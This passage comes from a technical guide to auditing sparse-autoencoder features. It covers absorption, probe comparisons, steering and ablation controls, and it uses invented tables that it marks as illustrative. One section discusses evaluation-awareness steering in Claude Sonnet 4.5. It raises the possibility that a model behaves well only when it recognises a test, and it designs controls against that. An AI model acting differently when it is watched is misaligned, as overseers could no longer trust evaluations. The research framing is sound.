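The people who write the first three sets should see the description but not the latent's activations or the developer's examples, because people who have seen those tend to imitate them. Passages in all three sets should be about the same length, since a longer passage gives the latent more chances to fire. Someone else then labels every passage without knowing which set it came from.

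The best near misses differ from a positive example in a single detail. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent that fires on the name of a function when the function adds two numbers, but not when it multiplies them. In similar tests, their code-error latent fired on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme and on a division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. These are good tests, but there were only a few, and the researchers could see the activations as they chose the next one. An auditor would write a couple of hundred tests of each kind in advance and add correct code that looks wrong, such as a program that raises an error on purpose.

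The results might look like this. The numbers are invented, and the intervals use the Wilson formula from the previous section.

| Set | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clear positives | Fires on 186 of 200 | 89% to 96% |
| Paraphrases and translations | Fires on 140 of 200 | 63% to 76% |
| Near misses | Fires on 30 of 200 | 11% to 21% |
| Ordinary text | 150 of 200 sampled firings are correct | 69% to 80% |

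The first two rows measure sensitivity and the last measures specificity. The near-miss row shows what kind of mistake the latent makes. The intervals assume independent passages, so ten rewordings of one sentence should count as little more than one passage. At three minutes each, the 600 written passages take about 30 hours per feature. Running them takes little compute because the auditor needs only one latent and the layers of the model before it.

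### False alarms when the concept is rare

Specificity has to come from ordinary text because it depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a concept occurs in 1 of 10,000 passages, and the latent fires on 90% of those and on 0.1% of the rest. In a million passages:

- 100 contain the concept, and the latent fires on 90 of them.
- 999,900 do not, and the latent fires on about 1,000 of them.

Only 90 of about 1,090 firings are correct, or 8%. In general, if *π* is the share of passages that contain the concept, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the rate of false firings,

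$$\text{specificity}=\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

As with detection scores, a test with equal numbers of positives and ordinary passages would hide this, and the latent would score almost 100%. To reach a specificity of 50% on real text, it would have to fire on at most 0.009% of the passages without the concept. The word "specificity" can also mislead, because in medicine it means the share of negative cases that test negative, which here is 99.9%. A developer who reported that figure would be correct, but many readers would think it meant the latent is almost never wrong.

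The auditor can measure specificity by running the latent on ordinary text and labelling a random sample of 200 firings. At the rates above, 200 firings would take about 180,000 passages. Sensitivity is harder to measure on ordinary text, since a reader would have to read 10,000 passages to find one example of the concept. Even the 160,000 snippets in Anthropic's follow-up would contain only about 16 examples of a concept this rare. A language model can search much more text, but the examples it overlooks are left out of the test. These are probably the subtle ones, so the measured sensitivity will be too high.

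### The coffee latent that fires on coffins

Ronge and colleagues tried to test Anthropic's claims but had no access to Claude, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and assumed that different models develop similar features. They took their dictionaries from Llama Scope, a public collection with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. A language model had written the descriptions of the latents. The team worked with small, handmade sets of text.

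Some of the 2024 findings held up. A latent in layer 18, described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", fired on coffee passages in English, German and Japanese. The researchers also wrote sentences to match each level of Anthropic's 0-to-3 scale, and the latent's activation rose with each level. Anthropic had instead started with text on which a feature fired, then rated that text. Writing the text first can reveal when a latent fails to fire on relevant text, as well as when it fires on irrelevant text.

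Other latents failed on near misses:

| Description | What the latent fires on |
|---|---|
| References to coffee (layer 29) | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | "Exposure" in any sense, including photography |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
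| Climate change and its impacts | Almost 97% of all tokens |

Labels also failed to separate similar latents. Layer 18 has five latents whose labels mention coffee, and the researchers chose ten terms to suit each label. The matching latent responded most strongly for only two of the five lists. When the researchers used the latents to steer the model, the results were fragile.

These findings can't refute a claim about Claude 3 Sonnet because the dictionaries are far smaller than Anthropic's, the examples are hand-picked failures, and the coffin latent is close to the model's output, whereas Anthropic worked at the middle layer. The study also gives no failure rate. But it shows that a convincing label can seem correct until someone tests the right word. Testing a few dozen near misses would have exposed most of the failures it reports.

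### Telling a bad label from a bad latent

When a latent doesn't fire on passages that fit its description, the developer can say the description is wrong, as with automated scores, and will often be right. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write ten sentences from each latent's description and counted how many pushed the latent above half its recorded maximum. With the default descriptions on Neuronpedia, only 16% to 38% did, depending on the model and layer. Using descriptions from a model the researchers had trained to write better ones raised this to between 27% and 58% for the same latents. One latent, described as responding to web development code, didn't fire at all on a sentence written from that description but fired strongly on one about the core library of Dart, a programming language. Half the maximum is a demanding threshold, so some of the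 sentences counted as failures probably did activate the latent weakly.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test latents without using descriptions of them. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity score is the share of new passages on which it fires. They applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for the open model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. With only ten passages per latent, a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time, so chance may explain some of the 82 low scores, but not the 23 at 0.2 or less.

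To check that the new passages were good enough, the researchers mixed 62 that had failed to activate their latent with real activating passages and unrelated ones. Human judges, who didn't know which was which, found 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the latent's real examples. The figure for passages that did activate the latent was similar, at 83%, so the failures came mostly from the latents rather than the passages.

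An auditor can combine the two methods. If a latent fires on passages written from its examples but not on passages written from its description, the description is probably wrong or too broad. If it fires on neither, the latent itself misses text it should fire on. A good score on the second test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new passages closely resemble text that already made the latent fire. This may be why Tian and colleagues found high sensitivity for most latents, while Anthropic's own test found that its showcase latents missed most of what their descriptions covered.

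Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. It may be lower still in Anthropic's 34M dictionary, although nobody has measured the trend at that size. The figures for large dictionaries may also be too high, because the researchers excluded rare latents and those that no longer fired on shortened versions of their own examples. At a million latents, these exclusions removed 79% of the latents.

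### Feature absorption

Some gaps in a latent's firing result from how dictionaries learn. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. The paper calls this effect feature absorption.

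The sparsity penalty rewards absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation for the word "short" is their sum. Two separate latents would each fire at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points along the sum would fire at √2 and rebuild the same activation for a penalty of 1.41λ. The dictionary therefore incurs a lower penalty if the general latent does not fire when the specific one does. This can happen with any pair of concepts where one always implies the other. In a simulation with four known concepts, Chanin and colleagues got perfect recovery when the concepts occurred independently, but absorption appeared when they made one concept occur only alongside another.

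"A is for Absorption" found that general latents sometimes fail to fire on inputs covered by a more specific latent. This failure, called absorption, appeared in every language-model dictionary tested, several hundred in all, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't remove it. Absorption is a serious problem for safety claims because a general latent for deception might fire on most lies but miss the kind that has its own latent, and a specificity test would not detect the gap. An auditor should therefore read the passages where the latent should have fired but didn't, and look for something they share. If there is a pattern, the auditor should look for another latent that fires on those passages and whose decoder direction partly overlaps with the general latent's.

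The developer may reply that a family of latents represents the concept together. Anthropic's follow-up did find other latents that covered some, but not all, of what the showcase latents missed. An auditor can test the developer's claim fairly if the developer lists the family before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer can keep adding latents until they cover every positive. Adding latents also adds false alarms. In the earlier example, ten latents that each fire wrongly on 0.1% of passages could together do so on up to 1%. At that rate, even with a sensitivity of 99%, only about 1% of the family's firings would be correct.

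### From web text to chat

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained on text without customer-style conversations, so a feature may behave differently in those conversations, where it matters most. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an interpretation should hold outside the data it came from. They cite the usual example, a refusal feature from chat data that failed to generalise to web text, but the original experiment compared two dictionaries and did not test the same feature on both kinds of text.

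*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) compares two dictionaries of the same size trained on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using web text and the other using chat logs. The researchers already had a refusal direction, computed by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The chat dictionary had a latent that fired at the end of harmful requests and matched this direction fairly well. The web dictionary had no latent that matched as well. Its closest one fired on words like "bomb", and it took more than 32 of its latents to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single chat latent did. The researchers suspect that harmful requests are too rare in web text for the dictionary to learn a separate latent for them.

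The ordinary scores barely reflected the web dictionary's lack of a clean latent for refusal. On chat data, it explained 75% of the variance, compared with 81% for the chat dictionary. The study covers one tiny model and one dictionary of each kind, and larger dictionaries might do better. The result is still a good reason for an auditor to run every test set twice, once as plain text and once in the model's chat format, and to accept a label such as "refusal" or "sycophantic praise" only if it passes in the chat format.

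### Comparison with a trained classifier

A low sensitivity score is hard to interpret alone, because the model may not represent the concept at that layer. A probe can help the auditor check this. It is a simple classifier that learns a weight for each number in the activation and compares the weighted sum with a threshold. The auditor trains the probe on some of the passages and tests it on the rest, using different writers for each part so that it can't rely on a writer's style. The auditor then sets the threshold so that the probe fires on as much ordinary text as the latent does. If the probe detects 95% of the positive test passages and the latent detects 60%, the activation contained information that the latent did not capture. If both do badly, the cause may be the model or the choice of layer.

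The probe has an advantage because it learns from labelled examples and the latent does not. But anyone who wants to detect a known concept can usually collect some examples, so this is the comparison that matters in practice. In Chanin and colleagues' study of first-letter detection, no dictionary's latents performed as well as a probe.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, on 113 datasets, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They trained probes on up to 128 dictionary latents and compared them with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations. To imitate a practitioner, they picked the best method on one part of the data and scored it on another. Adding the dictionary probes to the available methods didn't help, even with few examples or very uneven classes. With ample data, they picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average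 score was slightly lower than without the dictionary probes.

Dictionary probes also tended to do worse when the test text differed from the training text. One latent for "living room" had an AUC (the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one) of 0.99 in English. In French its AUC fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge and coffee examples show that some latents are less narrow, so a claim that a feature is multilingual needs its own test. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), which studies whether a model recognises that a question has an answer, also found that probes beat latents on familiar kinds of data and that latents generalised inconsistently to new kinds.

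Other researchers have reported better results for dictionaries. In 2024, an Anthropic team found that dictionaries slightly beat ordinary probes, and in 2025, Gallifant and colleagues found that dictionaries had an advantage on safety-related data. Kantamneni and colleagues reply that the Anthropic result came from one dataset and that both comparisons used weak baselines. When they repeated part of the work with latents from every token of a passage instead of only the last, the dictionaries' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token.

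The same study includes one result in favour of latents. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, many labels appeared to be wrong. On those sentences, a single latent agreed with the corrected labels much more often than an ordinary probe did, presumably because the probe had learned from the faulty labels. A latent can also reveal a concept that nobody thought to collect examples of, which a probe can't do. Losing to a probe would therefore refute a claim that a latent is the best available detector, or that it captures everything the model represents about the concept at that layer, but not the claim that the latent responds to its concept.

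## Rerunning steering experiments

A latent can detect its concept well without influencing what the model writes. To test a causal claim, the auditor steers the model by setting a latent to a chosen value during generation, then checks whether the text changes as expected from the label. Templeton and colleagues found steering "remarkably effective" and took it as compelling evidence that their labels describe how the model uses its features. However, they show only one output for most of these effects, so readers can't tell how often an effect occurs or whether any disturbance of the same size would cause it.

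### How clamping works

Templeton and colleagues treat each activation as the sum of the dictionary's reconstruction and the reconstruction error. They clamp one latent inside the reconstruction, leave the error as it was, and pass the new sum to the model's later layers. They do this at every token, including those of the prompt. Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, everything except the chosen latent cancels out:

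$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+(v-a_i)\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert}$$

Here *a*ᵢ is the latent's activation before the change, and *v* is the value it is clamped to. In code, for one token:

```python
def clamp(h, multiple):
    x = h * scale                             # the dictionary's scale
    a = relu(w_enc @ x + b_enc) * length(d)   # current activation of the latent
    v = multiple * recorded_max
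    x = x + (v - a) * d / length(d)
    return x / scale                          # back to the model's scale
```

The code needs only one encoder row and one decoder direction, so steering with the 34M dictionary takes hardly more compute than running the model. For the same reason, successful steering is no evidence about the other latents or the quality of the reconstruction.

In the toy dictionary from the first section, the third latent fires at 4.8 on the activation (3, 4). If its recorded maximum is 6 and the auditor clamps it to twice that, or 12, the activation moves by 7.2 × (0.6, 0.8) to (7.32, 9.76). On the activation (1, −1), where the latent is inactive, the same clamp adds 12 × (0.6, 0.8), giving (8.2, 8.6). Many other studies add a fixed amount at every token instead, so a strength of 5 in one paper may not be comparable to a strength of 5 in another. Even a strength of zero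 differs between the two methods, because clamping to zero removes the latent wherever it was active, while adding zero has no effect.

Some steering code discards the reconstruction error and passes on only the altered reconstruction. With the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, this could remove up to 35% of the variance at every token, and the output might change even if nobody altered a latent. The auditor can check for this by setting *v* equal to *a*ᵢ, which should leave the model's predictions unchanged.

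Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp latents to values outside their observed range to get interesting results. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum, and found that the model typically breaks down at around 100 times the maximum, for example by repeating one token indefinitely. Even ten times the maximum can change the activations a lot. If Sonnet's activations had 8,192 numbers, their typical length on the dictionary's scale would be about 91. If a latent's maximum were 20, clamping it to ten times that would add a vector of length 200. If that vector were at right angles to the original activation, the result would be 2.4 times as long as the original and have a cosine similarity to it of only 0.41 (1 means the same direction).

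### Repeating the published examples

With the Golden Gate Bridge latent set to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. To repeat this, the auditor uses the same prompt, chat template, steering strength and sampling temperature (which controls randomness) and generates 100 outputs with different seeds. If none of them shows the effect, the true rate is probably below 4%. The published output could still be a real but rare sample, in which case it would be weak evidence of what the latent usually does.

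The code-error latent has three published effects, and the auditor should report a rate for each:

- At three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for correct code.
- At minus five times, it ignored a real bug and gave the output that correct code would have produced.
- At minus five times, with an extra line marker at the end of the prompt, it rewrote the function without the bug.

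Templeton and colleagues warn that the rewriting depends on details of the prompt, so a low rate of rewriting would not contradict their findings. If all the examples fail, the auditor should first suspect the set-up, especially the recorded maximum and the scale.

### Varying the strength and the prompts

Next, the auditor tests whether the effect extends beyond the published examples. For the bridge latent, the auditor might use nine strengths from −10 to 10 and 200 prompts, including questions about the model itself, travel questions and unrelated tasks such as recipes. For the code-error latent, the auditor would use the 200 correct snippets from the audit plan, plus snippets with known bugs for the negative strengths.

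Anthropic ran a study of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet five months after the original paper. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features related to social bias and political views, at nine strengths from −20 to 20. The researchers measured general knowledge with two standard tests, MMLU and PubMedQA, and bias with multiple-choice questions, sampling ten answers to each. Steering between −5 and 5 did relatively little damage to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The bridge example used a strength of ten, well outside the range, although the bridge latent was not among the 29.

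Within the range, some features worked as labelled. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But the same feature increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The original paper had not reported such mismatches, but Anthropic now described a disconnect between the contexts that activate a feature and the behaviour it produces.

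Ronge and colleagues had mixed results when they steered Llama 3.1 8B. A coffee latent made the model name coffee as its favourite drink, and a latent for regret turned a cheerful prompt about summer into a sad story. Other latents behaved strangely:

| Latent's description | Prompt | Output as strength increases |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball without steering, soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
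| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Coffee at 5, tea first at 6 and 8, with broken grammar starting at 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird without steering, American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

They found that steering worked best in the middle layers, was chaotic in early ones and had little influence in late ones. They also point out that finding a safe range from general-knowledge scores doesn't show that steering works, because a latent that does nothing would get excellent scores.

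These examples come from one fixed random seed at a temperature of 0.5, so the switch from baseball to soccer could be ordinary sampling variation. The paper also describes its arithmetic in two ways. According to the main text, the code adds a multiple of the latent's current output, which would do nothing where the latent is inactive. According to the appendix, the strength multiplies the latent's direction, which would have an effect everywhere. An auditor would need the code to repeat the experiment reliably.

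A sweep can also show that a label holds only at some strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in the small open model Qwen3-1.7B that fires when the model says that, as an AI, it has no feelings. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about itself contained such a disclaimer. Turning the latent up lowered that rate to 34.4% at a moderate strength and to zero at a high one, although the label would predict that it stayed high. At the moderate strength, the model often talked like a contemplative philosopher. Most of those answers were repetitive, but the researchers found a less repetitive case in Gemma-2-2B. Turning down a similar latent there made the model speak as "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%, and 89% of the answers passed a test for repetition. A screen of 50 latents in the Qwen model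 found no other coherent switch in style. The researchers don't conclude from this that such switches are rare, because Qwen's text had already become incoherent at the strengths that changed its style.

### Matching the size of the disturbance

A large push in any direction can change what a model writes, so the auditor also runs matched controls on the same tokens. At token *t*, the control is

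$$\mathbf{x}'_t=\mathbf{x}_t+|v-a_{i,t}|\,\mathbf{r}$$

where **r** is a direction of length one that stays the same throughout an output. The auditor can draw **r** at random from all possible directions or use the decoder direction of another live latent. Both are worth running, because the model may be less sensitive to an arbitrary direction than to one that its activations often use. The auditor should also compare the lengths and directions of the altered activations, since two changes of the same size can move an activation differently.

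Personal data is a good test of these controls. In *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes. They then tried to stop the models from reproducing names, patient IDs, phone numbers and email addresses. For each combination of model, layer and type of data, they chose the latent that most reduced the log-probability of the correct data on a separate set of examples, and subtracted twice that latent's contribution wherever it fired.

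Seventeen of the 36 combinations looked successful by the usual standard, which is a large enough fall in log-probability. The threshold was 0.3, or a fall of about 26% in the probability of a typical token. The researchers then also required that the correct tokens fall in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and that both effects be at least five times as large as those of matched random directions. Only one combination passed. Three passed when the researchers lowered the factor from five to two.

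Their results also show why an auditor needs both kinds of control:

| Combination | Against random directions | Other latents with a stronger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Names, Llama, layer 16 | Latent far stronger | 0 of 20 |
| Names, Llama, layer 8 | Latent stronger | 14 of 20 |
| Names, Gemma, layer 20 | Latent weaker | 20 of 20 |

At layer 8 of Llama, the latent would have looked specific if Lee and colleagues had compared it only with random directions. The layer-16 case shows that the test can be passed. It was also the only evaluated case that left the model's other abilities intact, with accuracy on three knowledge tests changing by at most one point. In two failed cases, accuracy fell by 12 to 34 points. The failure rate is weak evidence about named features in Claude, because the dictionaries were small and choosing latents by log-probability may have favoured directions that do general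 damage.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared the kinds of damage caused by steering latents and by steering matched random directions, which changed the activations' length and direction by nearly the same amounts. When they turned down three latents at once in the Qwen model, 7 of 72 outputs kept the layout of a recipe or set of instructions but filled it with meaningless codes, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random directions. Five other sets of three latents produced none in 360 outputs, although they caused more ordinary breakdowns. The damage therefore depended on the particular directions. But the three latents had labels related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, which give no reason to expect garbled recipes, so a latent can pass a matched control and still have the wrong label.

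### What to record

The auditor should save every output with its prompt, strength, direction and seed, and measure four things.

The audit plan needs to define *the rate of the claimed effect*. For the bridge latent, identifying as the bridge and mentioning the bridge are separate effects. A simple word search may miss cases. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that their keyword test for refusals was almost always right when it flagged one but detected only 57.5% of them. At the highest steering strength, the test agreed with an independent judge half the time.

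*Fluency* checks need to catch heavy repetition as well as endless loops. On the Qwen disclaimer latent, the usual detector flagged none of the 96 outputs at the moderate strength as broken, but only 12 were free of heavy repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found the repetition by counting distinct words and repeated five-token sequences. The auditor can report how often the effect appears in fluent text as well as in all text.

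To check for *side effects*, the auditor runs tasks unrelated to the feature's label, such as general-knowledge questions, arithmetic and recipes, at the same steering strength as the main test. Templeton and colleagues clamp the feature on the prompt's tokens too, so steering may disrupt how the model processes the question as well as how it generates the answer. A second run that clamps the feature only on the answer's tokens helps separate these two effects.

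Blind judging is difficult when an output keeps mentioning a bridge, because the output reveals which latent was steered. One solution is to mix outputs from steering ten latents with unsteered outputs and outputs steered in random directions. For each output, the judge picks the label that fits from the ten latents' labels, or "none". Guessing among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time, and the judge can't favour the latent under test without knowing which outputs came from it.

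Testing one latent at nine strengths, with 200 prompts and five samples per prompt, produces 9,000 outputs. Running 20 control directions on the same prompts at one strength, with one sample per prompt, adds 4,000. At 100 tokens per output, the total is 1.3 million tokens per latent. People could check a random 400 of these outputs in about seven hours, at a minute each, and a language model could judge the rest.

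### When random directions also produce the effect

Suppose the auditor clamps the code-error latent to three times its maximum on the 200 correct snippets, then runs 20 matched random directions on the same snippets. These counts are invented:

| Condition | Outputs | With an error message | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Code-error latent | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Random directions | 4,000 | 1,800 | 45% |

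Steering with the latent raises the rate by 58 points compared with no steering, but steering with random directions raises it by 43. Random directions could easily have this effect, because error messages are common in Python sessions and a disturbed model may produce them by default. The latent's advantage over random directions is only 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 22. The audit plan required at least 40, so the broad claim fails. The latent still appears to have a larger effect than an average random direction.

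The auditor should also check the error rate for each random direction separately. Rates between 40% and 50% for all 20 would suggest that almost any disturbance of this size has the effect. The average would also be 45% if nine directions almost always produced an error and eleven almost never did, but those nine would then have higher error rates than the latent. Even if the latent had a higher rate than all 20, a latent no more effective than a random direction would have a one in 21 chance of the same result.

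The auditor may notice afterwards that the error messages from steering with the latent describe a plausible fault, while those from the random controls are garbled. That would be a real difference, but the auditor would need to test it on new snippets, because the plan was to count any error message.

### Choosing latents by their effects

Defenders of steering can reply that many studies pick the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that respond to particular input from latents that promote particular output. They compute the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction favours most, then turn the latent up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the best-ranked of those tokens becomes. Computing this output score takes one model run per latent.

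A latent that fires on "primary" had an output score near zero. Steering with it did nothing at moderate strengths and made the model repeat "school" at a high one. A latent for "hair" scored 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength added hair to a coherent sentence. About 60% of randomly chosen latents from two Gemma models scored below 0.01. Removing low-scoring latents roughly doubled how often the intended words appeared, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference.

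This is good evidence that some latents steer far better than others. The score may be difficult to apply to Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic's dictionaries use activations from the middle layer, and latents in the middle layers generally had low input and output scores. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers, but they judged whole passages, whereas the output score measures the effect on the next token. A latent for an abstract concept could shape a whole answer without promoting any particular word.

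Choosing latents by their effects also makes steering weaker evidence that their labels are correct. If a developer tries 1,000 latents and keeps the 50 whose outputs match their labels, the match no longer independently confirms those labels. The developer would have to report how many latents it tried, and the auditor would test the 50 it kept on new prompts. Steering with more latents at once doesn't solve the selection problem either. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that no method it tested improved consistently as researchers added more top-ranked latents.

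Khan and colleagues tried to predict how strongly a latent must be steered. For refusal-related latents, they looked for the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by ten points. Latents whose decoder directions had many close neighbours generally needed less strength. The strongest rank correlation was −0.546, over 73 latents in Gemma-2-9B. Correlations in Llama were between −0.16 and −0.27, and in Qwen3-8B there was no relation among the latents that reached the threshold. The method ranks latents but hardly predicts the actual strength needed, so an auditor could use it to decide where to start a sweep but would still need to run the sweep.

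Some latents are probably easier to steer because pushing a latent also pushes its neighbours, and those latents' neighbours pointed more towards refusal. The effect may come from a group of similar latents instead of the labelled one. As a control, an auditor can steer with several close neighbours at the same strength. If these work as well as the labelled latent, the evidence supports a claim only about the group. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects.

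### Prompting and simple steering vectors

A steering result can be real and still offer no advantage over prompting the model. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares steering methods by whether the output contains the target concept, is fluent and follows the instruction. Arad and colleagues compare its published scores for Gemma-2-9B with their own, and higher scores are better.

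| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, filtered by output score | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Difference of means, the simplest steering vector, is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. It beat the latents in AxBench's own results. With the filter, latents beat difference of means at both layers and ReFT-r1 at layer 31, but they scored only about half as high as prompting.

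Arad and colleagues say the filter improves scores two- to threefold, which is true relative to AxBench's published scores. Relative to their own unfiltered rerun, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge model may explain why their unfiltered scores were higher than AxBench's. The filtered average also excludes latents that failed the filter, while the other methods' averages were not filtered this way.

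Anthropic's evidence on Claude 3 Sonnet is more limited. In preliminary tests on abortion and immigration, the 2024 bias study found that prompting had on-target and off-target effects comparable to those of steering. Templeton and colleagues compared latents with simple steering vectors in seven cases. The vectors worked about as well as the latents in two and failed in five, including the code-error case. But the researchers built each vector from only one or a few examples and adjusted its strength by hand. They had also chosen only cases in which the latent was already known to work, so the comparison could not include one where a vector worked and the latent failed.

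An auditor can make the comparison fairer by choosing concepts before any steering, building vectors from one, ten and 100 examples, and giving every method the same number of attempts at finding a good strength. The comparison should also include prompting. If prompting works better, the developer can still claim that a latent influences behaviour, but not that steering is the better way to control the model.

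### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Steering has since become part of safety assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to use interpretability methods in evaluating a model for release. In one investigation, the researchers inhibited the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. They then examined how the model behaved in honeypot scenarios, which tempt it to misbehave, and in longer auditing conversations.

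A model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. If it misbehaves more after steering, that could be why, but there are at least two other explanations. Steering may have weakened its safety training in general, or the steered directions may represent suspicion of any kind, including suspicion of a harmful request. The controls therefore matter as much as the main result, and an auditor should ask for the outputs of every control run.

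To rerun a steering experiment, the auditor would need the exact model, the steered directions, the layer and tokens where they were applied, their strengths, the scenarios and the grading instructions. The auditor would also need to know whether the directions came from a dictionary or from comparing prompts, because the choice of control depends on it. The natural control for a dictionary latent is another latent from the same dictionary. If a direction came from comparing prompts, the auditor can build control directions from unrelated pairs of prompts.

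The auditor would run the honeypots without steering, with the claimed directions, and with controls of equal size. To check that the steering has its labelled effect, the auditor would ask the steered model to tell test transcripts from real ones, since the model might stop mentioning a test that it still recognises. The auditor would also make plainly harmful requests with no sign of a test, to see whether the steering makes the model less cautious in general. Misbehaviour may be rare in every condition, so the auditor needs many runs. If the model misbehaved in 2% of runs with controls and 6% with the claimed direction, the auditor would need about 370 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

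## Rerunning ablations

A latent can pass every steering test even if the model doesn't normally use it, because steering often forces the latent to a value it would never otherwise take, such as the negative values Templeton and colleagues used on the code-error latent. The auditor tests whether the model normally relies on a latent by removing only that latent's contribution on ordinary text. If the model uses the code-error latent to detect bugs, it should miss some when that contribution is removed.

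### Removing a latent

Ablation is the clamping formula from the steering experiments with *v* set to zero. It subtracts the latent's contribution from the real activation and keeps the reconstruction error:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-a_i\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert}$$

In the toy dictionary, the third latent contributes (2.88, 3.84) to the activation (3, 4). Subtracting that contribution leaves the reconstruction error, (0.12, 0.16).

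*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes another valid method, which is to run the model on the reconstruction with and without the latent and compare the outputs. Both runs have to use the reconstruction, or the difference would include the reconstruction error.

The auditor then works through these steps:

1. Choose 200 prompts on which the claimed behaviour occurs, and record how often the latent fires on them.
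2. Remove the latent at every token and measure the behaviour again, for instance as the probability that the model reports an error.
3. Measure unrelated behaviours on the same text.
4. Repeat with 20 matched controls, such as other active latents scaled to the same size or random directions.

This takes 4,400 runs per latent, including one unaltered run per prompt. Each run is short if the auditor measures next-token probabilities, because the model doesn't have to generate text.

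Step 3 uses the same text because removing a latent changes nothing where it doesn't fire. A test on unrelated text, such as recipes, would therefore find no side effects for almost any latent. For the code-error latent, the auditor could instead check whether the model still closes brackets correctly in the buggy snippets. Bal divides the change in the target by the average change in everything else, so a ratio near 1 indicates general damage.

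The auditor should keep the result for each prompt, since opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latents in many contexts and found that few of them changed the output in a consistent direction.

### Zero, mean or resampled values

The auditor can also set the latent to its average activation, or to a value drawn at random from other text, instead of to zero. For a rare latent, the average is nearly zero anyway. A latent that fires on 1 token in 10,000, with an average strength of 5 when it fires, has an overall average of 0.0005. But if a latent fires on 90% of tokens with an average strength of 10, its overall average is 9, and setting it to zero puts the model in an unusual state. Setting it to the average removes the variation but keeps the latent at its usual level.

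*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts different ablation values on one scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one. On this scale, the original activation of 6 is 1, the midpoint of 4 is 0, and the false statement's activation of 2 is −1. Setting the neuron to a dataset average of 3 gives −0.5, while setting it to zero gives −2, well past the false statement's value. The two ablations can therefore have quite different effects. The problem is smaller for sparse latents. If a latent has an activation of zero on the matching statement, setting it to zero gives exactly −1.

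Templeton and colleagues clamped latents to zero, so the auditor should use zero to repeat their results. For latents that fire often, the auditor should also try resampled values.

### Gradient attribution

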